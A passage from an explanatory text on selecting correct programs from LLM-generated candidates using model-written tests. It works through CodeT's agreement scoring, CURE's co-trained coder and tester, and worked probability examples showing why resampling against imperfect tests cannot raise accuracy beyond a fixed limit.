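A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use tests to pick one of its programs. If no trusted tests exist, the model can write tests itself, but some of its expected answers will be wrong.

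Suppose a model writes ten programs for the maximum-subarray problem and ten tests. Nine tests are right, but the tenth expects 0 for [-3, -1] instead of -1. Six programs are correct and pass only the nine right tests. The other four wrongly start `best` at 0, so they return 0 for [-3, -1] and pass all ten. Choosing the program that passes the most tests therefore picks a wrong one.

*CodeT* (2022) reduces this risk by counting programs as well as tests. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass. The six correct programs pass nine tests and score 6 × 9 = 54, while the four faulty ones pass ten and score 4 × 10 = 40, so the method picks a correct program. On HumanEval, it raised the pass@1 of code-davinci-002, a Codex model, from 47.0% to 65.8%.

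The method assumes that programs that agree are probably right. If six of the ten programs start at 0 and only four are correct, the scores become 60 and 36, and the method picks a wrong program. When the same model writes the programs and the tests, a misreading of the problem can easily affect both.

A short calculation shows when more tests help. Let *t* be the share of model-written tests whose expected answer is right. A correct program passes those and fails the others, so its pass rate is about *t*. Suppose a wrong program passes a share *u* of the right tests and a share *v* of the wrong ones. The correct program then leads by

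$$t - \big(t u + (1-t) v\big) = t(1-u) - (1-t)v.$$

With *t* = 0.6, *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.1, the correct program passes 60% of the tests and the wrong one passes 34%. Adding more tests would make the correct program almost certain to be chosen, even though 40% of the tests are wrong. But if the wrong program shares the test writer's misunderstanding, *u* might be 0.8 and *v* 0.5. The wrong program would then pass 68% of the tests, and adding more would make it almost certain to be chosen. The outcome depends on the sign of the difference between the two programs' pass rates, just as it depends on the sign of *J* in training.

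*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to widen this lead. Its method, CURE, has one model write both programs and tests. It rewards tests that correct programs pass and wrong programs fail, using trusted tests from the training data to determine which programs are correct. For Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, CURE improved the accuracy of single programs by 5.3%. It improved the accuracy of programs selected from several candidates with the model's own tests by 9.0%. Selection presumably gained more because it benefits from both better programs and better tests.

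### The limit on trying again

Another way to use tests is to keep generating programs until one passes. With perfect tests, a model that is right even 1% of the time will eventually succeed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, explain why this fails with imperfect tests. Each attempt may produce a correct program or a wrong one that passes, and either ends the search.

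Suppose the model writes a correct program 5% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. In a single attempt, the chance of a correct pass is 0.05 and the chance of a wrong pass is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. However long the search lasts, the program that ends it is correct with probability

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.0475} \approx 51\%.$$

This is the same Bayes calculation that applies to any full pass. More attempts make it likelier that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program likelier to be correct:

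| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program | No program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| 50 | 51% | 48% | 1% |
| Unlimited | 51% | 49% | 0% |

A model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt would beat this weaker model no matter how many attempts it gets. If a benchmark graded the result with the same tests, the weaker model would score nearly 100% after 50 attempts. The developer can raise the limit only by improving the tests. Tests that accepted only 0.5% of wrong programs would raise it to about 91%.

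Stroebl and colleagues found that among programs that passed the HumanEval and MBPP tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Weaker models most need resampling, but the accuracy they can reach with it is therefore lower.

If a wrong program does harm, it can be better to stop after a few attempts. In a hypothetical example, a correct program scores 1 point, a wrong one scores −1, and giving up scores 0. Half the problems are easy, with a 50% chance of a correct program per attempt, and half are hard, with a 1% chance. The tests again accept 5% of wrong programs. The average score is 0.22 with one attempt and peaks at 0.36 with four. By then, nearly all the easy problems have a passing program, so further attempts mostly go to the hard ones, where five out of six passing programs are wrong. With 50 attempts, the average falls to 0.14, lower than with one.
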